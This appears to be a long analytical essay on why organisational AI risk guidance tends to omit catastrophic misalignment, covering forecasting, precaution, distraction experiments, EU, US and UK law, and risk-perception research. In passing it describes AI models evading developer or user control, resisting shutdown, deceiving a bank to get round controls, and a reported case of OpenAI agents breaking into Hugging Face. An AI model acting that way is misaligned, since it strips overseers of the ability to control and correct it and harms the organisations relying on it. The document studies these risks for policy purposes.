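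It might seem sensible to trust whoever has the best record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this is difficult with an example. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she badly overestimates very rare events. Call that floor ε. The two differ on only a fraction ε of events, and under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, the average difference on those events is also roughly ε. Their overall scores therefore differ by about ε², which luck easily hides. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

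N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million

This figure assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 1,000 questions on events with a true chance below 1% would be enough. Collecting that many would be hard but might be possible. A more serious problem is that a good record on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

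The objection applies well to the bank's invented one-in-100,000 chance of a payments collapse costing $100 billion. If that probability could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the country's expected loss is anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million a year. The expected loss from refund errors was $100,000, which falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't show which risk is bigger.

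*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions and to complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, but they say forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A bank that enters a wide range of probabilities in its own risk register restricts nobody's freedom, so their argument gives it no reason to leave the entry blank.

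### When waiting is too late

The precautionary argument starts from the premise that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede. A bank can learn from its agent's first hundred mistaken refunds and fix the agent, but nobody can revise the guidance after human extinction. The title of *Big bang, low bar* summarizes the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments build the capacity to respond now, because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, and warns that delay has its own risks.

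The argument against waiting for a demonstration is strongest for permanent harm. A national payments collapse would be terrible, but people could recover from it and write better rules, which they could not do after what Stix and colleagues call "strict" loss of control. Researchers can demonstrate separate steps toward such a catastrophe before it happens, for example by testing whether a model resists being switched off or whether one faulty instruction spreads among agents at several companies. Guidance would be much less likely to come too late if the evidence rule accepted proof of these steps than if it required the final event.

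Precaution also has drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent some misuse, but a cautious person could still reasonably oppose it, because it would leave more organisations dependent on the same models and a single flaw could affect them all.

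Precaution also provides no way to decide which scenarios deserve attention. An alien invasion, like an AI catastrophe, would be irreversible, but governments sensibly spend little on preparing for one. The problem gets worse if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because then any probability above zero outweighs every ordinary concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

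Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay objected that when the risk is unknown, policies should also help if it turns out to be high. Placing the burden there is reasonable for a ban on developing AI, but much less so for an off switch at a bank. The evidence a bank wants before adopting a control should depend on what the control costs and how easily the bank can reverse it. A bank could therefore run a yearly shutdown drill on fairly weak evidence, but would need far more before it stopped using AI to detect fraud.

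### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Their argument is a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of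 the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. A control group saw no headlines.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

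| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
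| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants also consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people care less about bias or job losses, though they don't show what years of such coverage would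 do.

The survey experiments are much weaker evidence about organisations than about individuals. A participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a hospital with two people to check its AI systems has a fixed number of staff hours, so a day spent on a shutdown drill leaves less time for checking the sepsis tool. The participants were also members of the public rather than risk managers, and none had a budget to divide. Committees, regulators and funders decide what an organisation works on, and they could neglect present harms even if every employee remained worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

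Work on catastrophic risks probably competes less with work on ordinary harms when the same controls address both. Limits on what an agent can access help against mistaken refunds, fraud and misalignment, so a bank that adds them to address one of these problems also gets protection against the others. A report on the bank's contribution to human extinction would share almost nothing with its other controls. A better test of distraction would track budgets and staff hours at similar organisations, only some of which had adopted guidance on catastrophic risks, to see whether checks for ordinary harms declined among the adopters.

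## The view that developers and governments should handle the risk

A hospital can take catastrophic misalignment seriously and still leave it out of its risk guidance because it believes developers and governments are better placed to prevent it. Hospitals already rely on a similar division of work for medicines. The manufacturer tests a new drug, a regulator reviews the results, and the hospital pharmacist checks the dose and the patient's allergies without being expected to repeat the clinical trials.

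Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that schedules operations and orders supplies. The hospital can't see how the developer trained the underlying model, and its staff probably couldn't interpret the training records if they had them. The hospital also can't halt work on the next model. If it cancels its contract, the developer loses one customer and the model keeps running everywhere else. The developer can examine the model's internals, test it for deception, retrain it or decide not to release it, and a government can order the developer to do any of these things. There are also far fewer frontier developers than hospitals and banks, so a government can examine each developer more thoroughly.

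Legal scholars generally think the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for preventing it. They call this party the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from Guido Calabresi's work on accident law. The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise gave most responsibility to developers and governance bodies. But the panel counted regulators and standards bodies as governance bodies, and they write much of the guidance for practitioners.

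Until recently a risk manager who wrote "developer" in the owner column was relying on the developer's goodwill. Several laws have changed that.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum death toll or financial cost.

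A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding either way, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers who sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. They do this for major decisions such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and a hospital has no say in either decision.

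The code lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible sources of loss of control. European guidance for developers therefore requires work on a risk that NIST's profile left out as speculative.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including those from models that get around oversight while the developer is using them internally.

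New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the definitions close to California's.

| | Harm covered | Loss of control | Deadline for reporting incidents |
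|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Significant effects on the EU market, with no fixed number | Developers must always assess it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | One of the listed routes to catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as SB 53 | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

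These laws considerably strengthen the case for leaving the model's risks to the developer. They also give developers a lot of discretion, because each developer writes its own framework and, under the EU code, makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. The European Commission can still order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, so a developer with a weak framework would have to publish and follow it, but might not have to improve it.

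### What British practitioners can see

Britain has no legislation specific to AI, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Existing regulators apply the law in their own fields, while the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and researches how to keep them under control. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a statement included in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026).

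In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), does include loss-of-control scenarios.

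A hospital emergency planner who checks what the government has published on AI risk will find little about loss of control. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks, and its entry on AI is explicitly about frontier models. The entry discusses bias, privacy, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs, energy use and an arms race between countries, and a diagram adds the design of biological weapons. It warns that rapid advances could outpace safety measures, but it doesn't mention a system that evades human control. The government recommends that organisations use the analysis in workshops, where staff combine several risks into a scenario and follow it up to 20 years ahead. Staff could include loss of control in a scenario, but they would have to think of it themselves.

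The UK government published a new National Risk Register on July 14, 2026. An accompanying introduction, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. It describes AI as a chronic risk that also makes cyberattacks faster and easier, but does not mention loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) lists cyberattacks on water, police and data systems among the seven new risks. Another new risk is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A fault in an AI model that many organisations share would be fairly similar, except that the CrowdStrike software did nothing to stop people removing it.

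The DSIT register would help most, but it is the hardest to see. In early 2024 the previous government said it would start publishing the register that spring, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. In December 2024 a minister in the new government said only that it was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unless the government has published the register since, a planner can learn that it contains loss-of-control scenarios but not what happens in them or what a hospital should do. The government has published confidential risk information before. The 2023 National Risk Register described 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and many of the additions had previously appeared only in a confidential assessment, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register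 2023*.

The word "chronic" also describes only part of the problem. The government uses it for long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, and uses "acute" for sudden events that need an emergency response. The House of Lords Library's briefing distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI properly, from active loss of control, in which a system undermines their efforts to supervise it. Passive loss of control is chronic, but if AI agents at many hospitals began ignoring instructions one weekend, that would be acute. The government does require the owners of acute risks to consider how AI could make them worse, which may cover some of these cases.

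A good defence of the British approach is that the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, so a hospital with backup generators and paper records is partly ready for an AI disaster that nobody has listed. These backups help when a hospital loses a service, but they are less useful when the service is still running and doing harm, because staff then need to know which systems to disconnect and who can order it.

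### When each side relies on the other

In January 2026 another member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged to pose a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, did not name any power to stop a release. He answered that AI "should be regulated at the point of use", with help from sectoral laws, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave the example of procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector.

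The hospital omits catastrophic misalignment because it expects the state to deal with developers, while the state says that AI should be regulated where people use it, which includes the hospital. Each position is reasonable alone, but together they could leave nobody responsible for the risk. European and American law reduces the problem somewhat, since British hospitals use many of the same models. They benefit if the EU makes a developer fix a model, although they have no influence over whether it does.

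The member who questioned Jarvis also asked DSIT how the government coordinates preparedness for loss of control. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied in March by describing AISI's research and the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals. This research could make a loss of control less likely, but it isn't a plan for responding to one. The government may well have plans it doesn't publish. It also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study emergency response. In July 2025, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it and procedures for raising the alarm.

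Each risk in the UK's national assessment is formally assigned to a lead department, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For AI, a central team in DSIT identifies the responsible departments, and DSIT handles measures that cut across them, according to a 2024 answer on Parallel Parliament. These arrangements leave unclear who is responsible for the connections between developer, supplier and user.

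### Information that nobody has to pass on

The safety chapter of the EU code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". Under the code, developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it. But few developers would foresee ten neighbouring hospitals each letting one agent order drugs, book operating theatres and edit patient records.

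Only some information passes the other way, from developers to the organizations that use their models. *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models* describes how the code has developers document a model's capabilities and limitations for the authorities and downstream users. Under the AI Act, developers owe this duty to companies that build the model into their products, so the software company that sold the hospital its agent would receive the documents, while the hospital would get whatever its contract provides for. Detailed reports on systemic risk go to the EU's AI Office.

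Early warnings can also get lost. If a bank's AI agent kept issuing refunds for an hour after staff told it to stop, and lost $200,000, SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. The law does cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, even without an injury, but it does not cover a model deceiving a bank. The bank may think it has an isolated software fault, but someone who saw similar reports from 30 banks in the same month would suspect the model.

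British doctors report suspected side effects to the drug regulator through the Yellow Card scheme, which the government set up after the thalidomide disaster, so the regulator can notice patterns that no single hospital would see. Reporting for AI is much less settled. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

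Four days later, on September 8, the government took something like a first step by publishing its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with DSIT's central team, which is preparing common scenarios and mapping their causes. Information would then flow both ways between departments and DSIT. But the toolkit only encourages this, and it is addressed to public bodies. The committee had also written to Narayan at a different department from the one named in the toolkit, so civil servants might be unsure where to send the log.

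Australian evidence suggests that such gaps exist. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes a study in which Australian researchers applied the UK's national risk method to AI and had 64 experts assess five national-scale threats, including unreliable actions by agents. The researchers concluded that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but that risks to national security were falling between their areas of responsibility. This is expert judgement rather than a record of failures, but it supports the division of labour for ordinary risks and counts against it for the largest ones.

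### Bank supervision before 2008

Something similar went wrong in British banking. From 1997 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, the Bank of England monitored the stability of the whole system, and the Treasury was responsible for the law. In a 2009 review of the financial crisis, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, found that the FSA had concentrated too much on individual firms, while the Bank's analysis of the wider system had not led to action. He described the problem as "underlap" rather than overlap, a term he took from Paul Tucker, a senior official at the Bank.

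An example with invented figures shows how firms can pass every individual check while the system becomes fragile. Ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same mortgage security. Each correctly tells its supervisor that it could sell its whole holding in two weeks, because buyers will take $10 billion every two weeks. If all ten need to sell at once, the sales will take 20 weeks, and prices will collapse long before then. The supervisor could not discover this by examining any one bank alone.

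Hospitals' backup plans could all fail at the same time. For example, ten hospitals might run their scheduling on AI agents that share a model, and each might plan to call the same staffing agency if its agent has to be switched off. An inspector might approve all ten plans. If the developer then found a dangerous fault and withdrew the model, all ten hospitals would call the agency on the same morning, and it may not have enough staff for them all.

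The comparison has limits, because the AI problem is harder in two ways. Bank supervisors before 2008 had a rough understanding of mortgages and could have added up the exposures from existing accounts, whereas nobody has comparable records of which hospitals depend on which AI models. A misaligned system might also resist attempts to contain it, which a bank's losses don't do.

The reforms after the crisis give more support to the division-of-responsibility view. Parliament created a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England to look for risks across the financial system and act on them, and the Bank began running the same stress test on all the largest banks at once. The banks supplied data, took the test and held more capital if they did badly, but nobody asked them to develop their own theories of how the system might collapse.

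### The cost of duplicating developers' duties

Defenders of the division of labour can fairly reply that sector guidance on catastrophic misalignment would mostly produce paperwork. England has roughly 200 NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. If each had to assess whether a frontier model was aligned, it would write to its supplier, and the supplier would forward the developer's published safety report. The trust's staff would lack the training to evaluate the report, so they would file it, and the model would be no safer.

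This view is right about duties that would duplicate the developer's, but not about things that only the user can do. The Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit cited in the House of Lords Library's briefing, recommends keeping autonomous AI out of critical services such as energy, water and health. A developer could forbid such uses in its terms, but a hospital decides what its own agents can access. Britain's guidance to regulators says it is vital to be able to intervene in a system's operations and interrupt them, however safe the system seems. For an agent inside a hospital, that requires someone on site with the right password.

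Sector guidance could therefore leave model alignment to developers and ask hospitals only which models they depend on, what those models can access, how staff would switch them off and keep working without them, and which odd incidents they have seen. A central body would have to collect the answers and look for shared dependencies, as the Bank of England now does for banks. Each hospital's part would take a few days a year.

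## The view that practitioners misjudge unfamiliar hazards

Practitioners may discount catastrophic AI scenarios because they misjudge them. A bank's risk manager has dealt with fraud, bad loans and computer failures, but has never seen AI agents bring down a country's payments. People find it hard to take a danger seriously when nothing like it has happened. If this explanation is right, the manager would leave the scenario out of the risk register even if there were good evidence for it and nobody else was handling it.

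Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge unfamiliar hazards. Their best-known findings fit this explanation poorly, because they suggest that ordinary people would worry a great deal about catastrophic AI.

### How psychologists measure perceived risk

The standard method, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, goes back to *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes that study in detail and reports a replication with few changes.

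Fischhoff and colleagues chose 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and vaccinations. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands about each one.

Some participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed five times as risky got 50. Others scored the benefits the same way. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Last, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much skill can do to prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it arouses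 dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

The researchers then average the ratings across all participants, so each hazard has one number on each scale. The table shows a few of these averages from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the study, in which 75 American adults gave usable answers online in 2013.

| Average rating, 1–7 | Dread | Kills many at once | Unknown to those exposed | Delayed effect |
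|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Handguns | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Food colouring | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Bicycles | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Many of the scales overlap. Hazards that arouse dread also tend to seem fatal (a correlation of 0.75 in the 2013 data), and hazards that the people exposed don't understand tend to be ones that scientists don't fully understand either (0.85). Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions to account for such overlaps. With two dimensions, and with each scale adjusted to have an average of zero, it describes hazard *h*'s average rating on scale *j* as

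rating(h, j) = a(j) × dread(h) + b(j) × unknown(h) + error

Each scale has its own weights *a* and *b*, which are the same for every hazard and show how closely the scale reflects each dimension. Researchers name the dimensions afterwards, based on which scales have large weights. Dread risk covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and in later studies also uncontrollable. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In the table, food colouring is high on the unknown scales only, handguns are high on dread only, and nuclear power is fairly high on both.

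Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, made the two dimensions widely known. It drew on a larger survey which, according to Gregory and Mendelsohn's *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (1993), asked 175 people to rate 90 hazards, from hair dyes to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two dimensions 35 years after the original study, and their participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the original participants had (a rank correlation of 0.83).

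Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Dread mattered far more than familiarity. Among 95 lay people, the correlation between perceived risk and dread was 0.68 across the 30 hazards. The correlation with familiarity was only 0.05, so unfamiliarity alone did little to make a hazard seem more or less risky.

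Unfamiliarity matters more in how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The answers correlated with dread (0.58), with the unknown dimension (0.71), and most closely with the two combined (0.92). People learn nothing new about buses from a crash that kills 27 people. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it convinced many people that engineers did not understand reactors well enough, and it cost the industry far more than the damage to the plant.

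### What the experts did differently

Slovic and colleagues also gave the list of 30 hazards to a group of experts. The table shows how four groups ranked some of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business and professional club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
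| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed technical estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year. They put motor vehicles, smoking and alcohol at the top and nuclear power two thirds of the way down. The lay groups' rankings followed annual deaths less closely, even though their own estimates of those deaths were fairly similar to the technical ones. The rankings differed mainly because lay people meant more by "risk" than deaths in an average year, and gave weight to things like the chance of a disaster and the threat to future generations.

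The difference between the groups was one of degree. Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed the larger survey and found that expected deaths were the second most important influence on how risky lay people thought a hazard was, after the threat to future generations. But expected deaths had no detectable effect on dread, so a lay person could know that a technology kills very few people and still dread it.

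### Why catastrophic AI is an awkward case

Catastrophic misalignment seems to fit the description of a dreaded hazard almost perfectly. It could kill many people at once, nobody could avoid it by being careful, and extinction is the worst possible threat to future generations. It also seems to be an unknown hazard, because it is new, its causes are hard to observe and scientists disagree about it. If AI catastrophe had been on the 1978 list, the League of Women Voters would probably have placed it near nuclear power. The classic research therefore predicts that lay people would be very concerned about it and strongly support regulating it, rather than discount it.

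This view predicts a discount for catastrophic AI scenarios only if practitioners judge risk as Slovic's experts did. A bank's risk manager who ranks hazards by the harm they have done so far will put refund errors near the top and AI catastrophe at the bottom. Risk managers plausibly do rank hazards this way, since they routinely work with loss records. NIST's rule that a risk needs an existing evidence base would have much the same effect.

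Even then, the manager would have to count recorded deaths rather than expected ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a one in 100,000 chance of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people. There would almost certainly be no recorded deaths so far, but the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. The experts in the 1970s had technical estimates for most of the 30 hazards, so they rarely had to choose between the two. For AI catastrophe, counting recorded deaths gives zero, and estimating expected deaths requires a probability that nobody knows.

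The idea that practitioners judge AI by recorded harm is a hypothesis, and no published study seems to have tested it on risk managers or on the people who write guidance. *AI-CyberDoSpeRT*, by Bogodistov, Stafyeyeva and colleagues, comes closest. It surveys managers, but it measures their awareness of cybercrime that uses AI. A manager could be very alert to AI-written phishing emails and never have thought about loss of control.

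Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving risk managers a list of AI hazards, from mistaken refunds to a national payments collapse, and asking them to rate each for overall risk, dread, familiarity, past losses and expected losses. If the hypothesis is right, past losses should predict the managers' risk ratings much better than dread does, and the reverse should hold for a matched group of lay people. The managers might also dread an AI catastrophe as much as lay people do, but leave it out of the risk register for some other reason.

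### How different are experts from everyone else?

The hypothesis relies on a picture of experts that comes from research with serious weaknesses. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately.

One problem is that the classic group of experts had only 15 members, from a mixture of fields, as Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*. Another is that the experts differed from the lay people in more than expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, give the example of a study of the millennium bug, the date fault that threatened computers in 2000. Of the computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated,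 compared with 63% and 41% of the lay people. Sex and education both affect how people judge risk, so the gap between the groups' judgements may have had little to do with knowing about computers.

Most of the early studies also never checked whether the experts were right. Wright and colleagues did, by comparing how accurately insurance underwriters and university students judged the risks of life-threatening events. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups overestimated the risks, according to Thomson and colleagues.

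Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, suggests that people may instead form a view of a hazard first and choose their profession partly because of it. Someone who thinks nuclear power is too dangerous is unlikely to become a nuclear engineer. Similarly, a person who expected AI to escape human control might avoid a job deploying AI agents at a bank, or might go to work on AI safety. Either choice would leave the bank with staff who worry less about AI, even if the work itself changed nobody's mind.

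Thomson and colleagues tried to remove these problems by studying people who were alike in most ways except experience. They compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, although the trainees were about ten years younger. Each pilot rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100.

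The experienced pilots rated five of the 13 incidents significantly lower than the trainees did. Their average rating for electrical failures was 30, compared with the trainees' 50, and for lightning strikes it was 49, compared with 69. Four of the five were among the rarest incidents on the list. The experienced pilots' ratings also matched the true frequencies better. These results are the best evidence that experience can lead people to give rare hazards less weight, as the hypothesis about risk managers requires. The pilots with more flying hours were also more willing to choose the risky option in made-up scenarios, which the researchers suggest might be overconfidence.

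But the pilots could learn from past accidents, because after each one a committee goes to the site, works out how much each cause contributed and sends a report to every unit. Thomson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that professional judgement is good only when the task resembles the person's real job and the person gets accurate information about how past judgements turned out. If neither condition holds, we have no reason to expect a professional to do better than a beginner. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe likewise conclude that poor probability judgements are common where experts lack relevant data or feedback.

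Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is not part of a bank risk manager's job, and there are no reports of past AI catastrophes. The manager's low rating of the risk therefore deserves no more trust than a lay person's high one.

### What surveys about AI have found

Most research on how people see the risks of AI concerns ordinary uses. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of AI built for particular tasks, mainly in health care, consumer behaviour and finance. It identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences on perceived risk. These findings could help a bank that wants customers to accept its chatbot, but they provide little evidence about how people judge catastrophic risks.

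*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Most of the statements concerned work, health, art, politics and everyday life, but a few described catastrophes. Participants rated how likely each development was and how much risk it posed to them personally, among other things. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

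| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |

The public's answers fit the classic prediction fairly well. On average, members of the public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years, and they rated this as a high risk. The experts thought all three catastrophes much less likely than the public did. Low expectations of AI don't explain this, since the experts rated the 71 developments overall as more likely.

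The gap in perceived risk is less certain than the gap in perceived likelihood. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, because each person saw 15 of the 71. If their answers had a standard deviation of about 60 points, as in the survey as a whole, the margin of error on an expert average is about 24 points. The gaps of 42 and 56 points in the likelihood of losing control and of human extinction far exceed that margin, but the gaps in risk are only 13 and 12 points. The survey is therefore decent evidence that academics consider these catastrophes less likely than the public does, but not that academics would find them less alarming if they expected them to happen.

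Both groups rated the destruction of humanity as a lower personal risk than AI supervising their private life. Being killed is clearly worse than being watched, so participants must have included likelihood in their risk ratings to some extent. Some may also have answered carelessly, since the public's average rating for how useful the destruction of humanity would be was −29, on a scale that went down to −100.

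These experts were university researchers, not the practitioners in question. Their median age was 36.5 and 93 of the 119 were men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and slightly more women than men. Rowe and Wright warned about these differences. The survey also didn't include a question about why the experts thought catastrophe unlikely. They might have been judging by the lack of past cases, or had technical reasons to think AI won't become capable enough in ten years.

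The other survey sampled people closer to practitioners but asked about less catastrophic hazards. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT), to rate seven digital hazards (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Each participant gave every hazard an overall risk score from 1 to 7 and rated it on nine scales like those in the 1978 study.

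| Hazard, average rating 1–7 | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Identity theft | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Malicious software | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Generative AI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

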